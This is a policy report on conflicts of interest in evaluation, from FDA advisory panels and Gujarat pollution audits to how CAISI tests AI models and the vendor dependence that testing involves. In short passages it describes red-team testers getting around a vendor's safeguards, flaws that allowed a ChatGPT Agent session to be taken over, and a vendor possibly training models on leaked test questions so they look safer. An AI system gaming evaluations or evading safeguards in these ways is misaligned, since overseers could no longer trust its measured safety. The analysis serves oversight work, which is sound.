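Members with financial ties seldom change an outcome because there are few of them on a panel and the bias is small. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), the Milbank Memorial Fund's summary of the study, reports that a median of about 13% of members at a meeting had a reported conflict, or two people on a panel of 15. Even if both had ties only to the sponsor, a nine-point increase in each member's chance of voting in the sponsor's favor would add less than a fifth of a vote on average. A bias of that size matters when the panel is split almost evenly or when the FDA has seated several such members.

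According to the summary, owning shares only in the sponsor, or giving paid talks only for the sponsor, was also associated with more favourable votes. Speaking fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were associated with less favourable votes.

None of this proves that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because the doctor already believes in its drug, in which case the doctor would have voted yes without the fee. This distinction matters less to an agency choosing a panel, since the sponsor's advisers lean towards the sponsor either way. It matters more for remedies, because selling shares or ending a contract would remove the payment but not the belief.

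Panel members with financial ties may also know more. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) uses a model of voting to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias linked to their ties. Estimates from this line of research associate industry ties with both a higher chance of voting for a drug and greater skill. Excluding tied experts could therefore make a panel less biased but worse at spotting a bad drug.

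Later studies have mostly been smaller, and several found no association between ties and votes. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) covered 34 votes by the committee on stomach and bowel drugs, comprising 476 individual votes, and found no association. But members with ties to the sponsor cast only 33 of the individual votes. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 430 votes from tied members, and as many from untied ones, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 69%. Khan and colleagues' range of plausible values easily includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49, so the two studies do not conflict.

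| Study | Years | Evidence on ties to the sponsor | Estimate (above 1 means more yes votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 2001–2004 | 11 meetings | Risk ratio 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 2001–2008 | 39 meetings | Risk ratio 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |
| Pham-Kanter, ties to the sponsor alone | 1997–2011 | Drawn from 379 meetings | Odds ratio 1.49 (p = 0.03) |
| Khan and colleagues | 1998–2018 | 33 votes | Odds ratio 1.18 (0.56 to 2.39) |

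Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' financial ties and votes mixed. Most likely, ties in general have little effect, while members with ties only to the sponsor are modestly more likely to vote in its favor. The evidence for the second pattern comes mainly from one large study.

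### Influence that the disclosure form misses

The panel studies can count only the ties that members disclose, and most of the rules concern scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the panel members who represent patients and consumers. These representatives seldom take money from drug companies themselves, but many help run advocacy groups that do. At 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11% of the meetings, the sponsor of the drug under review funded the group.

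Representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting. The section of the FDA's form where they might report them, "Other Involvements," takes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties were, not whether they affected votes. Their count is probably low because they assumed a group had no drug company donors whenever they could not find its donor list.

The link between money and opinion is clearest among the public speakers at meetings. Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with financial ties had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Some sponsors pay for patients to travel to the meeting. Speakers do not vote, and a grateful patient may be sincere, but the panel hears from a selected group. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose who paid for them but cannot require it.

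The disclosure form misses almost all payments that come after the vote, because it asks only about current interests, arrangements under negotiation and some past work. Reporters at the journal *Science* found in 2018 that 40 of 107 physicians who had voted on panels later received more than $10,000 from the makers of drugs their panels had endorsed, or from competing firms. These payments need not be rewards, since companies want to hire leading specialists anyway. But an adviser who expects to be paid later has a reason to please companies, as the patent examiners studied by Tabakovic and Wollmann apparently had, and neither waivers nor recusals address that incentive.

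The FDA's choice of members can also shape a vote. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary, appointed for that meeting because of their expertise. The FDA acted against the majority of temporary members in 11 cases, and in nine of these the majority had favoured putting the drug on the market or keeping it there. It acted against the majority of permanent members in 17 cases, and in ten of these the majority had wanted the drug on the market. So when temporary members and the FDA disagreed, the temporary members were usually more lenient. The numbers are small, and the study did not cover members' finances, so the difference may simply be that specialists who treat the disease are keener to have another drug.

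### What the FDA does with the vote

Bias on an advisory panel matters more if the FDA follows the panel's votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched the panel's vote 88% of the time. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of factors other than trial evidence that affect approvals and found this agreement to be the most consistent result. Agreement does not prove that panels persuade the FDA. Daval and colleagues note that panels may predict what the agency was already going to do, or that the agency may arrange a panel to support the decision it wants.

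When the FDA departed from a panel's vote, it mostly did so in the sponsor's favour. It eventually approved 142 of 147 new drugs with a positive vote, but also 20 of 60 with a negative one. Many of those 20 approvals came years later, when the company may have had better evidence, so the FDA was not overruling the experts in every case. A year after the panels voted, the FDA had followed negative and positive votes at about the same rate. It rarely asked the panel again once there was new evidence.

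In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisory panel voted almost unanimously against it. A congressional inquiry later found what Forrest and colleagues describe as inappropriate collaboration between the agency and the drug's sponsor. Conflict rules for panel members could not have prevented that collaboration, because it involved the agency's own staff.

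The FDA has also consulted its panels less often, holding 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but 18 in both 2020 and 2021. An agency that decides when to seek outside advice can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it, although the cost of meetings and the pandemic may also explain part of the decline.

### What stricter rules cost

In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant. Policy & Medicine, a trade site, reports that the cap was 13% of participating members a year and that the FDA also halved the largest interest it would waive, from $100,000 to $50,000. GAO describes a cap that started at 95% in fiscal year 2008 and fell five points a year to 75% in 2012. These are probably percentages of the earlier waiver rate, since a cap of 75% of all participants would have restricted nobody.

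Waivers did become rarer. On the stomach and bowel panels in Khan and colleagues' study, members with conflicts cast about a third of the votes before 2006 and 8% from 2006 to 2010. That fall may have begun before the cap, so the law may not explain all of it. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but waivers did not return to their old level. GAO reports that between zero and almost 4% of participants had waivers each year from 2015 to 2024.

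Critics of the strict rules said the FDA would lose its best advisers. The Searle Civil Justice Institute noted that the qualifications that make experts attractive to a panel often bring them financial ties too. According to Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)*, the FDA's drug division still had trouble seating the right experts after the changes. One consultant asked whether a doctor should count as biased after giving an experimental drug to ten patients in a company's trial, or whether a panel on a rare disease should exclude one of the world's few specialists in it.

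Recusals measure how often conflict-of-interest rules keep experts out more directly than empty seats do, since a seat can be empty for unrelated reasons, as when the health secretary dismissed the government's vaccine advisers in 2025. According to GAO, 17 drug committees had 123 recusals in 2,566 invitations between June 2018 and September 2024, or about one in 21. The cancer committee, where companies fund much of the research, had 57 in 673, about one in 12, and received 24 of the 51 waivers. The two opioid committees had 15 recusals in 496 invitations and one waiver.

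On this evidence, screening for conflicts usually causes a moderate loss of expertise. A panel of 15 loses fewer than one member per meeting on average, and the FDA can often find a replacement. But the count leaves out experts the FDA never invited because of known conflicts, and losing one particular person can matter more than the average loss. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting about the heart risks of a diabetes drug that had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. They also found that seven of the 16 committees kept the share of appearances with conflicts to 20% or less, so a determined agency could often find experts with no ties.

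GAO's main criticism in March 2026 was that the FDA was secretive about how it judged conflicts of interest. The FDA used to publish a step-by-step guide to how it decided whether a member had a conflict and whether to waive it. It withdrew the guide in 2019 to update it and had still not replaced it, although a 2012 law requires guidance on how it reviews members' financial interests. Officials said in July 2025 that they had a draft under review. Without the guide, outsiders can see each waiver but cannot check whether the FDA applied the same test to everyone. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for new guidance and publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed.

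### Expert panels outside the committee system

In 2025 the FDA began holding what it calls expert panels, and GAO counted five that year. The FDA describes them as roundtable discussions in which independent scientists review evidence and offer recommendations for regulatory action. FDA officials told GAO that these panels are not advisory committees and that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to them. If they are right, the FDA can choose participants without balancing their views and does not need a charter or public notice.

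The legal argument against this position relies on the FDA's own description of the panel. The act covers groups that an agency sets up to obtain advice or recommendations, and a panel that the FDA assembles to recommend regulatory action seems to fit. The agency's best reply is that participants speak only for themselves, since the act generally does not cover meetings where officials collect individual opinions. That reply is stronger if the panel takes no vote and writes no joint report, and weaker if officials later cite the panel's view as a reason for a decision.

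The label also affects how conflict-of-interest rules apply. A participant with a conflict could not use the easier waiver test if the FDA had appointed them as a government employee, and would need no waiver if they had no appointment. The FDA did not seem consistently more tolerant of industry influence. In April 2025 its commissioner announced that it would remove industry representatives from advisory committees wherever the law allowed. But those representatives openly spoke for industry and had no vote, while a hand-picked panel of like-minded scientists could be more one-sided even if none of them had a financial tie.

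### What carries over to AI testing

The finding about exclusive ties is the most useful one for AI evaluators. An engineer who leaves an AI company with its shares and many friends there has the kind of tie that was associated with favourable votes in Pham-Kanter's data. Someone who has advised several competing vendors may be a safer choice, and CAISI could prefer such people when it needs outside help. Federal share limits don't distinguish exclusive ties from ties to several competitors, because they depend on the amount a person holds in the affected companies.

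Ties to competing vendors may balance each other when the question is whether one vendor's system is better or safer than another's, but they would not do so on every question. If an evaluator finds a danger that all the leading systems share, a frank report could hurt every vendor, so each tie would give an expert another reason to play the danger down. Lurie and colleagues found that experts with ties to competitors voted for the drug more often, which is consistent with this concern.

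Screening would deprive an AI testing body of more expertise than it does the FDA. Medicine has many specialists in universities and hospitals, and a member who sits out a meeting on one company's drug can return for the next. An expert with a large stake in one AI company, like the recruit with $400,000 of shares, may have to sit out nearly every test. The cancer committee had one recusal in every 12 invitations, and CAISI should probably expect a much higher rate if it applied the same rules to outside experts.

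The larger difference is that FDA panel members vote on evidence others have produced, while AI evaluators produce the evidence through measurement. Fifteen panel members share the decision, so the lean of a member with financial ties is diluted. If one engineer makes most of the choices behind an AI test, there are no colleagues to outvote them. The nine-point lean in the FDA data therefore doesn't show how far a biased evaluator could move a result.

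Bias among evaluators would also be harder to find, because CAISI has no votes to study. Pham-Kanter could detect a modest bias because FDA panel members had cast thousands of recorded yes-or-no votes under their own names. Lurie became an FDA official and then joined a consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI). In testimony published by CSPI (2024), he urged the FDA to keep such votes.

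CAISI could create a record similar to the FDA panels' votes by asking each reviewer the same question in writing, such as whether a system gives novices material help with a weapon, before reviewers see one another's answers. Five reviewers on each of the 40 or so evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 would have given about 200 answers, too few to detect a nine-point lean. But a lean as large as that of sponsors' advisory board members, from 60% to 88%, would probably be detectable with about 35 answers from reviewers with ties and 35 from reviewers without, if the answers were independent of one another.

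## What the testing agency needs from the companies it tests

An FDA panel can count on seeing a drug company's evidence, because a company that submits none cannot sell its drug. CAISI has no similar power over AI vendors. It needs a vendor's help at nearly every stage of a test, so the vendor can weaken a report by withholding that help, without approaching anyone who works on it.

### One evaluation from request to report

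Suppose a vendor plans to release a model in six weeks, and CAISI wants to know whether it would help criminals break into company networks.

CAISI first needs access to the model. The leading American vendors keep their best models on their own computers, so outside testers usually send questions over a connection that the vendor controls. If the vendor opens the connection ten days before release, any finding will probably come too late to change the product. The vendor could also supply an early version that differs from the one it sells. CAISI can check for this by repeating some tests after release, which its agreements also cover.

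The connection may also expose CAISI's questions to the vendor, which could train its next model to refuse those specific questions and so appear safer than it is. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards.

CAISI also needs a version of each model without safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it is unable to write one or its safeguards stopped it. They need to know because a criminal who gets around the safeguards can use the underlying ability. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests they sometimes don't.

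CAISI needs the vendor's internal documents as well as the model. The vendor's engineers have worked with the model for months, and they know which instructions and tools bring out its best performance and what their own tests found. Without the documents, CAISI has to rediscover this in the time available and will probably miss some of it.

Limits on computing time can also hide a model's abilities. Suppose the model succeeds at a difficult break-in on 5% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. An agency limited to ten attempts would therefore miss the ability more often than not, while a criminal could keep trying.

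Finally, CAISI may need the vendor's permission to publish. The American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so the original agreements allowed publication. Those reports don't show what would have happened if a vendor had objected.

Most of these restrictions make a system look less capable than it is. CAISI can help readers allow for this by reporting how many days it had for each test, which version it tested, how many attempts it made and which documents it saw. A finding of "no serious help for attackers" means much less after ten days of testing with the filters on than after six weeks with them off.

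A vendor can also refuse to take part. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, September 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI has a far larger budget than CAISI, so money alone doesn't secure access.

When a company refuses to let the agency test a model, outsiders can't tell whether it is short of time, worried about leaks or annoyed by the last report. Testers know that a company can refuse, so a manager who wants access to next year's model has a reason to soften this year's summary, even if the company never complains.

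### What is public about CAISI's agreements

The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. A company that broke one would have faced embarrassment but probably no legal penalty.

CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. When it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson said the older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The table compares the terms in the 2026 announcement with those in the 2024 one, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding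 AI Safety Research*, and lists the details missing from both.

| Term | In the announcements | Missing from them |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Before and after release | How early access starts, how long it lasts, how much computing time it includes |
| Safeguards | Developers frequently reduce or remove them for testing | Whether CAISI can insist on this |
| Exit | No terms | How much notice a vendor must give, and whether it can stop a test already under way |
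| Confidentiality | Testing can take place in classified settings | What CAISI must keep secret, and for how long |
| Publication | No terms | Whether the vendor sees drafts, can demand cuts or can block a report |
| Feedback | In 2024, suggestions for safety improvements, with the UK institute; in 2026, support for "voluntary product improvements" | When the vendor receives findings, and whether anyone records its reply |

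The announcements' most important omission is the publication terms. Readers can't tell whether a vendor may correct factual errors in a report, which would improve it, or veto the report, which would let the vendor control what the public learns.

The Commerce Department also removed the May announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In August the White House finalised a separate set of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who announced the tests gave no immediate details of the measures or of how the government would report results. The White House had still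 not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

General law protects vendors' secrets even when an agreement doesn't mention them. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime and loses their job. The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information may block a request for a test report, and the agency must normally give the company a chance to object before releasing the report. Vendors need some of this protection, since nobody would hand over an unreleased model without it. But a tester who thinks a superior has suppressed a finding can't safely publish it, because the same paragraph may also contain a vendor's secret.

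### The consortium and other ways in

NIST also runs a consortium in which companies and other organisations work on how to measure AI. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption, and invited more members. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, the members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits and state and local governments.

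The consortium's six task groups work on the methods that testers use, though the consortium does not test products itself. One group writes early drafts of testing standards for the private bodies that set them. Another, on chemical and biological security, is restarting. A vendor with a large policy staff can send people to every group, while a small nonprofit may have enough staff for only one. NIST accepts qualified organisations first come, first served, which does not correct this imbalance. A federal advisory committee, by contrast, must balance its members' points of view.

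Members also give up some freedom to speak. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limits their public comments about the consortium to a fixed statement and tells them to send articles such as op-eds to NIST for clearance. The fixed statement usefully stops vendors from advertising their membership as an endorsement, but the same rule could stop a university member from telling reporters that vendors had weakened a draft standard.

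Individuals cannot join the consortium. They can apply for a job or guest researcher post at CAISI, and nonprofits can propose joint work, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Anyone can comment on CAISI's drafts, including the current one on uplift studies. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that NIST alone will decide which consortium members take part in national security research. Outsiders therefore have more say on general methods than on tests of particular unreleased models.

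### Conflicts of interest held by a firm

CAISI can reduce its dependence on vendors by using outside firms to build or run tests, but those firms have interests of their own. When the government buys such work, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires contracting officers to look for organisational conflicts of interest and to avoid or reduce significant ones before awarding the contract. GAO, which hears complaints from losing bidders, described the three usual kinds of conflict in a 1995 decision involving Aetna's government health business.

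- **Unequal access to information:** a firm learns something confidential in one government job that helps it win another. A contractor that tested five vendors' models might learn their weaknesses and then bid against them.
- **Biased ground rules:** a firm helps write the requirements for a competition that it or its affiliate will enter.
- **Impaired objectivity:** a firm judges something that affects its own finances, such as its owner's product or a customer's.

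A barrier between two teams in the same company can keep confidential information from spreading, but it does much less to address impaired objectivity, because the whole company still gains from a favorable report. The agency would usually have to give that part of the work to someone else or waive the rule. Losing bidders can enforce these rules by protesting to GAO, but a vendor's rivals cannot sue under section 208 over an official's shares.

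The procurement rules on organisational conflicts of interest don't apply to NIST's agreements with consortium members or its agreement with Scale AI. These are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which Congress created in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with companies. The statute specifies that a CRADA is not a procurement contract. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and services but not money, and there is normally no losing bidder to complain. The statute also requires agencies to review the conflict rules for their own employees. NIST could choose to write the procurement safeguards into a CRADA.

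### Scale AI's chemistry benchmark

Scale AI tests AI systems and supplies developers with data to train them. It signed its CRADA with the US institute in February 2025. The first result, a benchmark (standard set of test questions) called DualChem, appeared in October 2026. Chemistry experts wrote 600 questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or harm (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Scale then ran more than 30 leading models on them.

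Between those dates, in June 2025, Meta, which develops its own advanced models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept a seat on Scale's board. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale before he joined the administration in 2025.

If this had been a procurement contract, all three kinds of conflict would have been worth checking for. Scale has the test questions and knows what worries government chemists, information that would help any developer that wanted its model to look safe. It wrote the questions, and a different set might have produced a different ranking. It also graded models in a market where its largest shareholder competes.

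Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta might not count as an affiliate under the procurement rules, which define affiliation by control. But the rules' definition of a conflict also covers other relationships that could impair a firm's impartiality, so a contracting officer could reasonably have asked Scale for a written plan to address any conflict.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and must itself analyse the results and make policy. Government experts also advised on the scope and on how to classify the questions. Those steps reduce the risk of biased ground rules more than the risk of impaired objectivity, since Scale ran the models and published its own account of what the scores meant.

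That account shows how open test results are to interpretation. Sehwag called the models' performance high, with an average score of about 50% and a best score of about 67%. In the same study, people's scores rose from about 32% without AI help to 48% with it. These participants had bachelor's degrees in chemistry, although Sehwag had told FedScoop that the team wanted to measure help for a novice. A government that wants to know what a complete beginner could do would need a different trial.

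Nothing in the published results suggests that Meta influenced them. The main finding, that models often recognised a risky question and answered it anyway, is unflattering to developers in general. Bias for or against particular vendors would be much harder to detect, and would show only if someone else repeated the tests. Sehwag's announcement mentions neither Meta's stake nor any safeguard against it. After the 2025 deal, Scale told customers that it remained independent and was still committed to protecting their data, but that general assurance does not specify who could see the DualChem questions.

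Kratsios's old job at Scale is weaker evidence of a problem. He does not run CAISI, and the one-year impartiality period for a former employer had ended well before October 2026. But his office helped write the AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI its current tasks. A published list of his recusals would help show whether he had stayed out of matters involving Scale.

CAISI could deal with most of these concerns without ending the partnership. It could write some of the questions itself and keep them from Scale, rerun the tests on models from Meta and its closest rivals, and publish any differences in the results. It could also require Scale to report changes in ownership, since a conflict check in February 2025 would have missed a sale in June. NIST has started to build its own test material. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a new programme would grade models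 on exclusive data.

### What drug companies' fees bought

An agency short of money could charge the companies it tests. The FDA has done so since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act because the agency had too few staff to review new drugs promptly. A company now typically pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug application that relies on clinical data. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drugs programme.

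A company's fee pays for the FDA to review its application but does not guarantee approval. In return, the FDA accepts performance goals, which it negotiates with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. It aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them, and on 90% of priority applications within six months.

Reviews did become faster. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The evidence on safety is less clear. Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) found no significant difference in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the fees began. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawals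 and severe new warnings. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected errors but kept its main conclusion.

These findings are compatible because withdrawals are rare, so a comparison of totals could miss a problem concentrated among rushed decisions. Reviewers may also take until the deadline on the more difficult drugs, in which case the deadline would not be the only cause. Still, the deadlines that came with the fees are a stronger warning for AI testing than the fees themselves. A vendor's launch date already acts as a deadline for CAISI, and a fee agreement that promised results by that date would make that deadline official.

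Drug companies pay FDA fees because they can't sell a new drug without the agency's approval, but in a voluntary system an AI vendor could stop paying by leaving. If CAISI relied on such fees, it would depend on vendors for its salaries as well as for access to their models. Fees would be safer if Congress made them compulsory, set them by a formula, and put them in a common fund that paid CAISI the same amount whatever it found.

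### Cooperation without a veto

Closer cooperation with companies can make tests better, and the best evidence for this comes from security work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes a joint effort under the AI Action Plan to protect companies from AI security risks. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI's testers had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic said it gave government testers several versions of its safeguards and information about how they worked, then redesigned parts after the testers got around them.

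The vendors wrote both accounts and chose which cases to describe. But the weaknesses were specific, the fixes benefited users, and it's hard to see how testers could have found as much without inside access.

The cooperation that produced these results does not require the vendor to control the report. Before anyone knows the results, CAISI and the vendor could agree on the start date, the minimum testing time, the number of attempts and access to a version without safeguards. The vendor could then have, say, ten working days to correct errors in a draft and ask CAISI to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. If they disagreed about a cut, someone outside both organisations could decide, and CAISI would publish the report's conclusion either way. CAISI would tell the vendor about security faults immediately and delay publication until the vendor had repaired them or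 a fixed period had passed.

A vendor in a voluntary scheme must be free to leave, but it could agree to give 90 days' notice and to let CAISI finish any test already under way. CAISI could also publish a list of the major models it had asked to test and the access it had received for each, which would give companies a reason not to refuse.

A vendor might reject these terms, especially if its rivals had easier ones. A single published agreement for every company would remove that excuse. The government could also use its buying power, since CAISI already supports the General Services Administration's evaluations of AI systems. If federal buyers required a test under the standard terms, a vendor that refused would lose federal sales.

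## Who chooses and pays private AI auditors

Auditors hired by AI companies will soon work in the same field as CAISI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about controlling advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and a committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved.

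On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

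Reports from private third-party auditors could end up replacing government tests. CAISI's budget is small, so a purchasing official who wants evidence about a model might accept an audit the vendor commissioned instead of waiting for a CAISI test. A White House that wanted a smaller CAISI could also cite the auditors as a replacement. The conflict statute, the waiver rules and the procurement rules for government contractors would not apply to an auditor whose client is the vendor.

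The Accord does little to fill that gap. Auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the Accord creates no legal duty to show the results to CAISI or the public. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Some signatories are also his donors. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president.

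### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and wastewater pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm could stay with one factory for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

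According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the pollution audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking them.

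Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

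The old system was badly corrupted. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one that barely passes, because a very low one may attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

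The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues could also show that it had not simply attracted more honest people, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often when the factory had not hired it. Some falsification continued, as 39% of particulate readings under the new system were still just below the limit, against 14% of the repeat readings.

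Factories under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was small.

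Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the package caused the results, because every factory in the new system received all of it and the sample was too small to split. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered. Reported pollution under the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the randomised result, because something else might have changed that January. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat visits mattered too, since auditors who had recently been through one reported more accurately even at factories under the old system.

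No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue, based on auditors' incentives, that the parts of the package depend on each other. Auditors could simply keep a higher fee or return some of it to the factory if there were no repeat visits, and they could still win business through a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned. A government that adopted only one part of the package could not cite Gujarat as proof that it would work.

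### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Well-known evaluators chosen and paid by the companies they assess have failed in richer countries too. Before 2008, banks that packaged home loans into securities paid credit rating agencies to grade them, and could switch agencies if they disliked the grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, reported in 2011 that one agency, Moody's, gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received its top rating that year.

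The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also faulty computer models, too few staff, the pursuit of market share and the lack of public oversight. Four of its ten members dissented from its account of the crisis. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite look at the conflict of interest more directly. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, inside a single agency, the team that monitored old ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. Günter Strobl and Han Xia found that ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

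In aircraft certification, evaluators have been even closer to the vendor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's employees approve much of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf, and at Boeing those employees stayed on the company's payroll. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people.

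The House transportation committee's majority staff concluded in 2020 that this delegation created inherent conflicts of interest, and that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees in that role said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it properly.

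An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020, though other inquiries condemned it, and doubted that more direct FAA work would have produced a safer aircraft. Congress kept delegation but tightened it that December, requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who does the delegated work and forbidding companies to interfere with them.

The internal safety teams in the Accord are in much the same position as Boeing's employees, while the outside auditors are closer to the rating agencies. The FAA's experience is also a warning for CAISI, because a government that leaves testing to others gradually loses the people who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

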